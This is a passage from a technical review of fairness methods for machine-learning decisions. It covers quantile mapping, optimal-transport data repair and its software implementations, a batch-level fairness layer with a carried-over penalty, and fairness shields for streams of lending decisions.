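On every dataset, rank mapping leaves the smallest gap and has the largest error. Compared with the in-processing method, it cuts the gap by about half and raises the error by about 12% on average. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the original gap. For the law students, rank mapping raises the error by 39% over the uncorrected model to remove a gap of only 0.11.

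The smallest reported gaps look suspiciously small. The Portuguese data cover 649 pupils, so a test set has about 195. Two groups of about 100 pupils drawn from the same distribution would typically show a gap of about 0.12 by chance, but the reported average is 0.02. The ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

Jiang and colleagues show why it can matter to match the whole score distribution. They predicted whether a bank's customers would sign up for a term deposit, dividing the customers into five age groups. One baseline shifted each group's scores by a constant to equalise the rates of positive predictions at a cut-off of 0.5. This reduced the disparity at that cut-off from 0.135 to 0.018, but the disparity averaged over all cut-offs and summed over pairs of groups rose from 0.61 to 1.06. Their quantile mapping reduced the two disparities to 0.016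 and 0.06, while the error rate at 0.5 rose from 9.4% to 10.0%.

The same mapping worked less well on the crime data, which Jiang and colleagues divided into eight groups by racial composition. The summed disparity fell from 7.65 to 0.68, but a penalty during training reduced it to 0.04. The training set had 1,495 communities, fewer than 200 per group on average, so small reference samples may partly explain the weaker result.

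### Closing part of the gap

Full parity may reduce accuracy more than an organisation will accept. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) lets the user limit the difference between the groups' score distributions. It gives exact formulas for two groups and squared error. Each formula preserves the weighted average of the groups' scores at every rank and reduces the gap between those scores. The reduction depends on how the user measures the difference between the distributions.

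In the running example the groups differ by 0.2u at rank u, so the difference is small at the bottom and reaches 0.20 at the top. Suppose the bank wants to halve it:

| What the bank halves | Difference at rank 0.25 | At rank 0.5 | At rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original scores) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The average difference | 0 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| The root-mean-square difference | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
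| The largest difference | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Limiting the average makes the lowest-ranked people in the two groups exactly equal but leaves much of the difference at the top. Limiting the maximum does nothing for the lower half of either group. The choice of measure therefore determines who benefits.

Generali Lince and colleagues find a similar contrast between two penalties. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance moves everyone's score part of the way toward the common distribution. Total variation counts only the people whose scores have no match in the other group, so it merges scores completely where that loses little accuracy and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper links the first penalty to egalitarian views of fairness and the second to sufficientarian views, which aim to bring as many people as possible up to an adequate standard. When the group label is available, all these versions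 use the same ranks as full parity and so need the same kind of reference sample.

### Several outputs at once

Some models predict several things about each person. A college might predict an applicant's chance of accepting an offer and chance of completing the degree. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses an example like the following to show that mapping each output separately can leave the combination unfair. Suppose both outputs have the same distribution in each group, but they rise together in the first group and move in opposite directions in the second. Each output alone satisfies parity, but if the college admits only people who score highly on both, everyone it admits comes from the first group.

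The rank method doesn't carry over directly, because pairs of numbers have no natural order. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) lists as an open problem the case where the underlying prediction has several components, such as a mean and a variance that both depend on the group. Li and colleagues replace ranks with a matching of stored records. For each pair of groups, they find the matching between records that gives the smallest total squared change. Averaging each record's matches gives an approximate barycentre. Computing the exact barycentre is NP-hard, but the approximation's total squared distance from the groups is at most twice the minimum. A second round of matching then assigns each record a target.

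This gives targets only for the people in the reference sample. For a new person, Li and colleagues take a weighted average of the targets of stored records from the same group, giving the most weight to records whose original outputs are most similar to that person's. The method still works for a single applicant, but the system has to keep the records' original outputs and targets.

The sample also has to be larger. In the main term of the error bound that Li and colleagues cite, halving the squared distance between a sample and its population takes four times as many people when there are up to three outputs, and 16 times as many when there are eight. Li and colleagues also apply the method to a 128-number summary of face photographs, where the same formula gives 2⁶⁴ times as many. The theory provides no useful guarantee at that size, so the evidence for the method there comes from experiments.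 When they predicted several labels at once for celebrity photographs and chest X-rays, the method was less unfair at the same accuracy than four other methods, including one that adjusts each output separately.

### Keeping the reference sample private

A reference sample consists of real people's data, and a system that uses it for every prediction may reveal information about them. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the method with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. Replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

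Their algorithm divides the range of scores into k equal bins and counts the people from each group of the sample in each bin. It adds random noise to every count and adjusts the noisy counts to form valid distributions. From these it computes a common distribution and, for each group, a table of probabilities for moving from one bin to another. To score a new person, the system finds the bin for their original score and draws a new bin at random using the probabilities in their group's table. This step uses only the tables, so the system no longer needs the sample.

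The noise in each count is typically 2/ε people, regardless of sample size. Xian and colleagues tested the method on records of 21,983 law school applicants in four racial groups, the smallest of which had 628 people in the training data. With 36 bins, that group averages about 17 people per bin. The noise is about 4 people at ε = 0.5 and about 20 at ε = 0.1, where it exceeds the average count. This fits their finding that the privacy setting made little difference until they used the strongest privacy or very many bins.

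The number of bins determines whether accuracy or fairness suffers. If n is the size of the whole sample, the extra error is roughly of the order

√(k/n) + k/(nε) + 1/k

The first term comes from the limited sample, the second from the privacy noise and the third from rounding scores to the nearest bin. Rounding affects all groups alike, so it adds no term to the bound on the fairness gap. Using fewer bins therefore always improves the fairness guarantee but eventually harms accuracy. With a single bin, everyone gets the same score, which is perfectly fair but can't distinguish between people. On the law school data, where the model predicts undergraduate grades between 1 and 4, using a single bin raises the mean squared error to 0.68. For accuracy alone, the best number of bins grows as the cube root of the sample size if the sample is large enough for the privacy noise to be minor.

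These experiments measure only the error that the adjustment adds, because Xian and colleagues gave the algorithm the true grades instead of a model's predictions. A real system would also have prediction error. They also tried many settings and reported the best trade-offs. An organisation that chose its settings by testing them on private data would weaken its privacy guarantee, unless it also used a private method to make that choice.

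## Data repairs defined only for the records they were computed from

The methods in the previous section adjust a model's scores, but an organisation can instead change the input data before it trains a model. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed a repair that replaces each value of a feature with the value at the same rank in a distribution common to all groups. The repair does not change the outcomes that the model learns to predict.

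Their illustration uses invented scores on the SAT, a US college admission test. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. At each rank, the common distribution takes the median of the groups' values. For two groups that is the midpoint, so its mean is 475 and its standard deviation is 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, and both get 625.

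If the repaired features carry no information about a person's group, any classifier that uses only those features will approve the groups at equal rates, no matter who trains it. However, Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, so combinations of features can still differ between groups, as with the college's two predictions in the previous section.

The loss of accuracy from repair varies a lot between datasets. On the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, full repair by sex reduced a classifier's balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high earners and on everyone else. On German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, balanced accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

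The formula for this repair also works for new records. Any new SAT score can be ranked within its group's distribution if someone has stored that distribution.

### Matching whole records

In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) repair whole records to deal with combinations of features. Because ranks don't work for several features at once, the method matches records in one group with records in the other. Suppose each group makes up half the population, and a bank holds two records from each, with income and savings both scored out of 10.

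| Record | Income | Savings | Repaired income | Repaired savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| b1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| a2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| b2 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Matching a1 with b1 and a2 with b2 gives squared distances of 8 and 4, a total of 12. Matching a1 with b2 and a2 with b1 gives a total of 60. The method uses the matching with the smaller total and moves both records in each pair to their midpoint. The two groups then contain identical records, so every classifier approves both groups at the same rate.

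For larger samples, the method computes a transport matrix with a row for each record in group b and a column for each record in group a. If γ_ij is the weight that connects record i to record j, and c_ij is the squared distance between them, the matrix minimises

Σ γ_ij × c_ij

Each row must sum to 1 divided by the number of records in group b, and each column to 1 divided by the number in group a. In the example, the row for b1 is (1/2, 0) and the row for b2 is (0, 1/2).

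Suppose a new applicant from group b, b3, has 4 for income and 5 for savings. This is exactly halfway between b1 and b2, but the matrix has no row for b3 and the method has no rule for making one. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) point out in *Optimal Transport for Fairness* that this kind of repair covers only the records in the original sample.

The bank could solve the problem again with all five records. The weights are then 1/3 for each record in group b and 1/2 for each in group a, so one-to-one matching is impossible. The cheapest solution keeps the old pairs and divides b3 equally between a1 and a2. Del Barrio and colleagues describe two ways to turn such a matrix into repaired data:

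- Averaging moves each record to a single point. With equal group weights, b3 gets 5 for income and 4.5 for savings. The repaired scores for a1 change from 3 and 3 to about 3.3 and 3.2, although nothing about a1 has changed. The two groups' repaired records no longer coincide, so parity is only approximate.
- Splitting turns b3 into two half-weight records, one with scores of 4 and 3.5 and the other with 6 and 5.5. It also splits a1 and a2, and the groups coincide again. But a bank that requires an income score of 5 would approve one half of b3 and refuse the other.

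The bank could also extend the original matching with the kind of weighted average that Li and colleagues use for models with several outputs. Since b3 is equally similar to b1 and b2, it would get the average of their repaired records, which is again 5 and 4.5.

Del Barrio and colleagues tested both versions on the Adult data, with five numerical features and sex as the protected attribute. They trained two classifiers on the unrepaired records of 27,325 people, then repaired 2,500 test records together. The ratio in the table is women's rate of positive predictions divided by men's.

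| Repair of the test records | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.50 | 0.168 | 0.48 |
| Each feature separately | 0.213 | 0.94 | 0.215 | 1.09 |
| Whole records, averaging | 0.218 | 0.94 | 0.227 | 1.10 |
| Whole records, splitting | 0.208 | 1.00 | 0.205 | 1.00 |

Splitting has exact parity and the lowest error of the three repairs. But the parity follows from the construction, because the method computed the matching from the test records themselves. The result gives no information about people outside those 2,500 records.

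Both papers also consider partial repair, which gives up some fairness for accuracy. Feldman and colleagues move each value part of the way to its target. Del Barrio and colleagues object that this can leave the groups completely distinguishable. If one group's values lie between 2 and 3 and the other's between −3 and −2, moving every value 80% of the way still leaves one group entirely above zero and the other below it. They prefer to fully repair a random 80% of records, which limits the gap in approval rates to 0.2 for any classifier.

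### What the software stores

Whether a bank can repair a new applicant's record therefore depends partly on its software. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, implements the method of Feldman and colleagues as DisparateImpactRemover. Its only repair function, fit_transform, computes the repair from a whole dataset and returns a repaired copy, but doesn't store the repair for later use. The documentation also lists fit and transform functions, but the class inherits these from a general template and doesn't add the repair to them.

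To repair test data, the user has to run `fit_transform` again, which computes a second repair. According to a note in the AIF360 source code, this repair matches the first only if each group's features have the same distribution in both datasets.

A large random test set roughly meets this condition, but a single applicant can't. An applicant's repaired score depends on who else is in the dataset. If the dataset consists of one woman with an SAT score of 750, the median across groups is her own score, and the formula leaves it at 750. But the classifier learned from data in which a woman with a 750 had a repaired score of 625. If a man with a score of 400 is added to the dataset, both of them get 575.

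The toolkit's latest release is version 0.6.1, from April 2024, according to Safety CLI's *Aif360* page. The stable AIF360 documentation still includes the note.

Two other implementations have the same limitation. Holistic AI's *disparate_impact_remover* has separate functions for fitting and transforming, but the fitting function stores nothing, and the transforming function recomputes the repair from whatever data the user supplies. The function of the same name in the R package fairmodels returns only the repaired data.

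By contrast, FairLib's *Disparate Impact Remover* estimates each group's distribution from the training data and reuses it for new records. MATLAB's *disparateImpactRemover* function does the same, storing up to 100 quantiles per group. Both can repair one applicant's record at a time, but they need that applicant's group label.

MathWorks demonstrates its function on census data, with race as the protected attribute, and applies the repair learned from the training set to a separate test set. The table gives each group's rate of positive predictions divided by the rate for white people.

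| Group | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian and Eskimo | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Other | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 79.6%. The stored repair works on new records for three of the groups, but the ratio for Black people barely improves and stays below four fifths. This may be because the function repairs each feature separately, so combinations of features can still differ between groups.

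### Learning the repair on a grid

Langbridge and colleagues address the missing row. They consider an organisation with a large archive that lacks group labels and a small reference sample that has them. For example, a company may have thousands of job applications but know the religion and gender of only the few applicants who answered a survey.

These repairs are meant to achieve conditional fairness, where each feature has the same distribution in every group within each level of an unprotected attribute, such as education. Differences that arise because one group has had less education remain, so the repaired data can still violate demographic parity overall.

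For each feature and each level of education, the method has four steps:

1. Lay a grid of equally spaced points between the lowest and highest values in the sample.
2. Estimate each group's distribution on the grid by smoothing the sample.
3. Compute the distribution midway between the groups' distributions, which is the barycentre from the previous section with equal weights.
4. For each group, compute a transport matrix from its own distribution to the midway one.

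Each row of these matrices belongs to a grid point instead of a person. Suppose the points are 10 apart and a new applicant has a value of 43. The system picks the row for 40 with probability 0.7 or the row for 50 with probability 0.3, then draws the repaired value at random using the weights in that row. It can therefore repair any value within the grid's range without the sample. Two identical applicants can get different repaired values. Langbridge and colleagues expect a finer grid to reduce this, because the matrices then approach fixed functions.

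The method no longer matches whole records, and it ignores correlations between features. A joint grid would quickly become unmanageable. With 50 points for each of the five features that del Barrio and colleagues used, it would have over 300 million points. For single features, the stored quantiles in MATLAB solve the same problem more simply.

The method also depends on three assumptions. New records must come from the same distribution as the sample, their values must lie within the sample's range, and the system must have their group labels or accurate estimates of them. (A later section covers group-blind transport, which needs no labels for individuals.)

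Langbridge and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 500 records in the sample and 5,000 in the archive, and on the Adult data, with 10,000 in the sample and 35,222 in the archive. In the Adult test, sex was the protected attribute and college education the unprotected one. The table shows how much the groups' distributions differ, measured by a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distributions are identical.

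| Feature | Sample: before | After | Archive: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, first feature | 7.49 | 0.09 | 6.28 | 0.39 |
| Simulated, second feature | 7.27 | 0.09 | 6.38 | 0.44 |
| Adult, age | 1.11 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Adult, weekly hours | 2.70 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 0.37 |

In the simulation, the repair removed about 99% of the difference between groups in the sample and 93% in the archive. On the Adult archive, it removed 72% for hours but only 43% for age. Langbridge and colleagues suspect that the Adult data are not stationary, because before repair the groups differed about twice as much in the sample as in the archive. Part of that gap may come from how they estimated the divergence, because the groups also differ more in the simulated sample than in its archive, although both come from the same distribution. The exact divergence for that distribution is 0.5 per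 feature, while the estimates were 6 to 7. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing repairs than for judging how much unfairness remains. The tests didn't measure how the repair affects a classifier's decisions or accuracy.

### Collecting enough records from small groups

A sample of 500 may contain too few people from a small group to estimate that group's transport matrix well. Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport*, add a stopping rule. After each new record from a subgroup, such as women with a college education, the method updates its estimate of that subgroup's distribution. It stops collecting records from that subgroup once an update changes the estimate by less than a threshold.

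The rule sets the number of records required separately for each subgroup, and the number depends on the shape of the distribution. By this definition, a subgroup suffers from representation bias if a random sample would on average contain fewer of its members than required. For example, if a subgroup needs 200 records and makes up 1.25% of the population, the random sample would have to include 16,000 people. Collecting records by subgroup avoids the need for such a large sample, but the organisation has to find people from each subgroup.

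In simulations, the quality of the repair stayed about the same when one level of the unprotected attribute shrank from half the population to 2.5%. Without the stopping rule, the repair was worse even when the two levels were equally common. In another simulation with uneven subgroups, if the reported logarithms are natural, the new method left about 0.5% of the original difference in records outside the sample, and the earlier grid method left 1.5%. The new method also distorted the data more, with a damage score of 0.43 against 0.33.

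Results on the Adult data show that testing a repair on the records used to design it can be misleading. For age, 0.4% of the original difference remained in those records, but 14% remained in other records. For capital gains, 14% remained in the design sample and 21% elsewhere. Capital losses showed the reverse pattern, with 56% remaining in the sample and 30% elsewhere. The older approach of matching individual records did worse on capital losses, tripling the difference even in the sample.

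The follow-up keeps the assumption that the distribution never changes, which Langbridge and colleagues call "particularly restrictive". The stopping rule also controls only how many records the sample contains from each subgroup, so if the job applicants who answer a survey differ from those who ignore it, collecting more answers won't correct the estimate.

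## Adjusting predictions for a whole batch or over a stream of decisions

AIF360's repair can give the same applicant different results in different datasets, because the software doesn't store the groups' distributions. The fairness layer of Troxell and colleagues has this dependence by design. As the last step of a neural network, it replaces a batch's raw scores with the nearest set that meets a fairness constraint, for example that the groups' average scores differ by at most a tolerance ε. If z_i is a person's raw score and y_i is the adjusted score, the layer minimises

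Σ (y_i − z_i)²

over all sets of scores that meet the constraint. When ε is zero and there are two groups, the solution is to move everyone in a group by the same amount, so that each group's average equals the average of the whole batch:

adjusted score = raw score − average of own group + average of batch

The table applies this to two batches of four people.

| | Group a, raw | Group a, adjusted | Group b, raw | Group b, adjusted |
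|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.45, 0.65 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.65 |
| Second batch | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.45, 0.65 |

Each batch averages 0.55 and includes the same applicant from group b, with a raw score of 0.5. In the first batch, group b averages 0.4, so the applicant's adjusted score is 0.65. In the second, group b averages 0.6, so the adjusted score is 0.45. A bank that approves loans for scores of at least 0.5 would approve this applicant only in the first batch.

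Equal averages also don't guarantee equal approval rates. In the second batch, the bank would approve both people from group a but only one from group b. Troxell and colleagues constrain averages instead of decisions because decisions jump from 0 to 1 at the cut-off. Constraining them would make the optimisation problem non-convex and prevent the network from training through the layer.

The adjustment to an applicant's score depends less on who else is in the batch as the batch grows. Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of each random batch comes from each group. The adjustment then typically varies by about 0.045 between batches of 20, but only about 0.0045 between batches of 2,000.

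Very small batches cause a different problem. A batch of one has no second group average, so the gap is undefined. In a batch of two with one person from each group, each person's score is their group's average, so the layer has to give both people the same score regardless of their files.

The layer also needs everyone's group label. Troxell and colleagues distribute their method as a Python package, fairness_training. According to its *FairModel* page, users can hide the label from the rest of the network, but the layer still receives it. Some constraints also need true outcomes. For example, the layer can equalise the groups' average prediction errors, but a lender can't use that constraint on new applicants because nobody knows yet who will repay.

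A network trained with the layer in place does not learn to satisfy the constraint without it. Troxell and colleagues prove that when a constraint is binding, the layer removes the part of the training signal that would push against that constraint. In the example, adding 0.1 to every raw score in group a and subtracting 0.1 from every raw score in group b would leave the adjusted scores unchanged. The training loss therefore does not reward closing the gap between the groups' raw scores, and the finished system still needs a batch.

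### When batches have different group proportions

Even if every batch meets the constraint, the gap across all batches together (the pooled gap) can exceed the tolerance. Troxell and colleagues prove that it is at most

ε + Δ × R × (1/p + 1/(1 − p))

Here p is one group's share of everyone scored, Δ is the largest difference between that share and the group's share of any one batch, and R is the largest absolute value of any group's average in any batch. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, each group makes up half of the total, Δ is 0.1, and R is 0.5. The bound is then 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.21, which is 21 times the tolerance.

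A gap of nearly that size can occur if scores can be negative. Suppose two batches have ten people each, with six from group a in the first and four in the second. Both groups average 0.5 in the first batch and −0.5 in the second. Neither batch has a gap, but over both batches group a averages 0.1 and group b averages −0.1. If all the averages lie between 0 and 0.5, the pooled gap can't exceed 0.11, because subtracting 0.25 from every score halves R without changing any gap.

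The same can happen with decisions. In an example adapted from Cano and colleagues, a bank receives applications from one person in group a and 99 in group b, and refuses them all. In the next period it receives 99 from group a and one from group b, and approves them all. The two groups' approval rates are equal in each period, but overall the bank has approved 99% of group a and 1% of group b.

The extra term in the bound disappears if every batch has the same group proportions. An organisation with a large stock of applications can assemble such batches. fairness_training's *Training Models* page describes a tool that does this for training data and drops any records that don't fit into a complete batch. Dropping a few training records does little harm, but dropping records at prediction time would leave applicants waiting for a decision.

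### A penalty that carries over between batches

For people who arrive a few at a time, Troxell and colleagues replace the strict constraint with a penalty, λ, that changes from batch to batch:

1. Set λ to 0 before the first batch.
2. For each batch, choose the scores that minimise Σ (y_i − z_i)² + λ × (batch size) × (gap).
3. Calculate the violation, which is (batch size) × (gap − ε).
4. Multiply the violation by a step size and add the result to λ, but never let λ fall below 0. The step size for batch number t is η/√t, where η is a constant that the user chooses.

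The penalty therefore rises after a batch whose gap exceeds the tolerance and falls after a batch whose gap is within it. This is a primal-dual algorithm, which means it alternates between solving for the scores and updating the penalty for violating the constraint.

When a batch has equal numbers from two groups, the algorithm raises the lower-scoring group's scores by λ and lowers the other group's by λ, stopping if the averages meet. Suppose the first batch from the earlier example, with a raw gap of 0.3, arrives repeatedly, the tolerance is 0.05, and η is 0.5, the package's default.

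| Batch | Penalty | Gap after adjustment | New score for the group b applicant with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Long run | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.625 |

The first batch gets no adjustment. The next eight get a larger adjustment than the tolerance requires, and the penalty then settles near 0.125, at which point the algorithm is adding about that much to every score in group b and subtracting it from every score in group a. A bank could apply such a fixed shift to a single applicant, much as it would apply a group threshold. It could also estimate the shift beforehand from a reference sample, so the algorithm is partly learning from the stream what that sample would have provided at the start.

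### What the long-run guarantee covers

Troxell and colleagues prove that the average gap within batches, weighted by batch size, is at most ε in the limit as the number of batches grows. Their bound on any excess over ε shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4) after T batches, so halving it takes 16 times as many batches. Convergence may be much faster in practice, as it is in the table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the average will be within tolerance after any particular number of batches.

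fairness_training's *Inference* page states this limit plainly. It also recommends resetting the penalty to zero at the start of each day or session in a production system, though not in the middle of a sequence that needs an aggregate guarantee. A bank that resets every morning starts each day with an unadjusted batch, and the number of batches never grows beyond what arrives in a day.

The theorem also limits the average of the batches' absolute gaps, which can differ from the pooled gap. fairness_training's *Core Concepts* page warns that the two coincide only when the group proportions are constant across batches. Even then, the pooled gap can be smaller, because gaps in opposite directions cancel when batches are pooled but not when absolute gaps are averaged. If the proportions vary, the pooled gap can be larger, as the two batches of ten show.

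In small batches, the average also varies by chance. Suppose a model has no gap between groups in the population, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. In batches with two people from each group, the size of the gap would average about 0.16. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would keep adjusting scores to remove differences due only to who happened to arrive together. With 32 people from each group, the average gap would be about 0.04.

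A batch with only one group has no gap to include in the average. If group b makes up 5% of applicants, a random batch of 20 has nobody from group b 36% of the time. The package's documentation tells users to make sure both groups are present, because an empty group can make the solver fail.

Counting the missing gap as zero, as Cano and colleagues do for their shields, would make the algorithm ineffective if every batch had one person. Every within-batch gap would count as zero, so the penalty would never rise and everyone would keep their raw score. The average within-batch gap would meet any tolerance, while a pooled gap of 0.3 would remain at 0.3. Troxell and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering arbitrarily small batches, but it is meaningful only when a batch has at least one person from each group.

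A batch containing only one group can still raise a fairness question. When a bank divides a continuous stream of loan applications into batches for computational convenience, its customers have no reason to care where the batches divide, so the relevant comparison is with everyone the bank scores, including people in earlier batches. If the batches are separate events, such as hiring rounds for different jobs, it is reasonable to argue that a one-group batch raises no fairness question because there is no other group to compare.

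Decisions about the early applicants are the hardest to justify. In the table, a bank with a cut-off of 0.6 would refuse the group b applicant in the first batch and approve an identical applicant in every later one. The theorem doesn't constrain how the bank treats the first thousand batches, because no finite number of batches affects a limit. This may be acceptable if the bank owes fairness only to the groups over the long run, but the people it refused at the start don't benefit from the later correction. A bank that thinks early applicants have an equal claim to fairness could review their cases once the penalty settles, or it could run the algorithm on past applications before deciding new ones, which requires a reference sample.

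### How the layer performed in experiments

Troxell and colleagues compared the layer with three alternatives. "Projection" trains a network without regard to fairness and applies the same adjustment afterwards, so comparing it with the layer shows whether training with the layer helps. "Penalty" adds the fairness gap to the training loss, with a weight chosen on validation data, and "strict penalty" gives the gap a very large weight. The two penalty methods don't need a batch at prediction time.

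The first test used 2,102 loan applications from the US Small Business Administration. The networks predicted default, and their average scores had to agree within 0.01 between rural and other businesses and between new and established ones. (Scores here and in the image tests were logits, the unbounded values that a network converts into probabilities.) The layer, projection and strict penalty all met the constraints in each of 25 random splits of the data. The layer's AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, averaged 1.46% higher than projection's. The strict penalty met the constraints by predicting the same outcome for every business, and its AUC fell by about 45%. Troxell and colleagues left out the ordinary penalty because they could not find a weight that reliably met the constraints without causing the same collapse.

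The second test involved predicting the hourly wages of 1,200 employees. Ten constraints required the average error to be nearly zero for both groups in each of five pairs: managers and non-managers, older and younger employees, men and women, people with and without a technical degree, and married and unmarried people.

| Method | Constraints met | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |
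| Projection | 10 of 10 | 0.0838 |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty, weight 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |

The layer's advantage over projection is tiny. Troxell and colleagues also object that projection lowered the predicted wages of 319 employees by up to 5% after the model had made its predictions, which they consider less transparent than using the layer. But the layer also changes the network's raw scores, although nobody treats those scores as predictions. The constraints also use the employees' actual wages, so this tests how well the methods describe known data, not how well they predict wages for new people.

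The image tests were larger. Networks predicted whether people were smiling in CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of faces, and whether they were over 30 in FairFace, which has over 100,000. Average scores had to match across race and gender groups to within 0.001 for CelebA and 0.0001 for FairFace. The table gives accuracy for five network designs.

| Network | CelebA: layer | Projection | FairFace: layer | Projection |
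|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.918 | 0.888 | 0.808 | 0.765 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.904 | 0.885 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.906 | 0.876 | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.915 | 0.893 | 0.762 | 0.739 |
| Small network trained from scratch | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.673 | 0.670 |

Training with the layer improved accuracy in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points. The penalty methods met the constraints but were only about 50% accurate on CelebA and 55% on FairFace. The extremely tight tolerances may have put them at a disadvantage. When Troxell and colleagues made the tolerances ten times looser, the ordinary penalty reached 70.5% on CelebA with ResNet-18 and 64.5% with Swin-T. It stayed at or near 50% on CelebA with the other three networks, and at 55% on FairFace. With the looser tolerances, the layer was still more accurate than projection in nine of the ten comparisons and tied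 in the other.

A further test shows how much small batches reduce accuracy. Every batch had the same group proportions. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on FairFace with the strict constraint and with the carried-over penalty.

| People per batch | 14 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict constraint | 0.594 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| Carried-over penalty | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0.769 |

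FairFace has 14 groups in this test, so a batch of 14 has one person from each. Requiring equal group averages then forces everyone in the batch to have almost the same score, and accuracy is barely better than the collapsed models' 55%. Troxell and colleagues write that the carried-over penalty can be slightly more accurate than the strict constraint in the smallest batches. But their algorithm uses the penalty for batches below a size threshold, and if their results are read by that rule, the strict constraint is more accurate there by up to two points. In batches of 64 or more, the choice makes almost no difference.

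The last test used 32 simulated datasets of 40,000 records each. They differed in group balance, in how strongly group membership affected the features and outcomes, in noise, in whether the outcomes followed a linear pattern, and in how narrow a range the predictions had to stay within. The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of the 32 datasets, depending on the batch sizes. Its median improvement over the other methods was about 8% with training batches of 2,000 and about 20% with smaller ones. (The main text gives the smaller size as 256, but the appendix gives it as 20, which would be a much harder test.)

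Troxell and colleagues chose the penalty weights on validation data, but the penalties still often failed on new data. With batches of 2,000, there were 11 violations. Seven had gaps of seven times the 0.05 tolerance, and four had gaps of more than 15 times the tolerance, or above 0.75 on outcomes with a standard deviation of about 1.

The layer did worse than competing methods on six to eight datasets when both training and prediction used large batches. All of these datasets required predictions between 0 and 3.5, but the outcomes averaged zero, so a large share of them lay below the permitted range. Troxell and colleagues suggest that the network is hard to train in such a restricted space, and that projecting afterwards may avoid the problem.

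The *Example* page in fairness_training's documentation is closer to real streaming. A network scores simulated people in batches of 64 with a tolerance of 0.05, and the expected output shows a gap of 0.0423 after 62 batches. Those batches contain 3,968 of the 4,000 people in the test set, and the remaining 32 don't fill a batch.

### Correcting a running total

Fairness shields avoid the problem of one-group batches because they compare approval rates over the whole sequence. The number of decisions is fixed in advance, and a shield works backwards from the last one. For every possible tally of applicants and approvals, it calculates whether accepting or overriding the next recommendation has the lower expected penalty, with an infinite penalty for an unfair final tally. In simulations with 100 decisions, models exceeded the permitted gap in approval rates in 44% of cases without a shield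 and in none with one.

The guarantee applies only to the final tally, not at earlier points, and it doesn't automatically extend to a longer sequence. When Cano and colleagues restarted the same shield for each of ten successive periods of 50 decisions, the cumulative gap stayed within the limit in about 96% of runs. Recalculating the shield from all past decisions at the start of each period raised this to 100%.

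A shield of this kind can suddenly switch from leaving decisions alone to forcing them. *Energy Shields for Fairness* replaces the switch with random overrides. If the next decision would move the running gap further from a chosen point, the shield reverses that decision with a probability that grows with the gap's distance from the point. The operator sets a burn-in period, during which the gap may take any value, and a range the gap should stay within afterwards. With suitable settings, the long-run gap converges to the target.

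The short-term guarantee applies only when the model's own gap is already within the permitted range, and it takes many decisions to become useful. For two equally common groups, a target of zero and a permitted gap of 0.1 in either direction, the bound needs about 24,000 decisions before it guarantees a 95% chance that the gap is in range at a given moment. This is probably far more than necessary, since an unbiased model that approves half of each group would reach the same chance after about 400 decisions without a shield.

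Early applicants still get different treatment from later ones. They have no guarantee during the burn-in period, and afterwards an applicant's chance of an override depends on earlier decisions. But the shield can handle applicants one at a time.

### Reserving places for each group

Some organisations have a fixed number of things to give out, such as flats or scholarships. *Online Multi-Class Selection with Group Fairness Guarantee* (Zargari, Nekouyan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to allocate them when people arrive one at a time, each decision is immediate and final, and nobody knows how many people will come. Its fairness requirement is that each group receives at least a set number of them.

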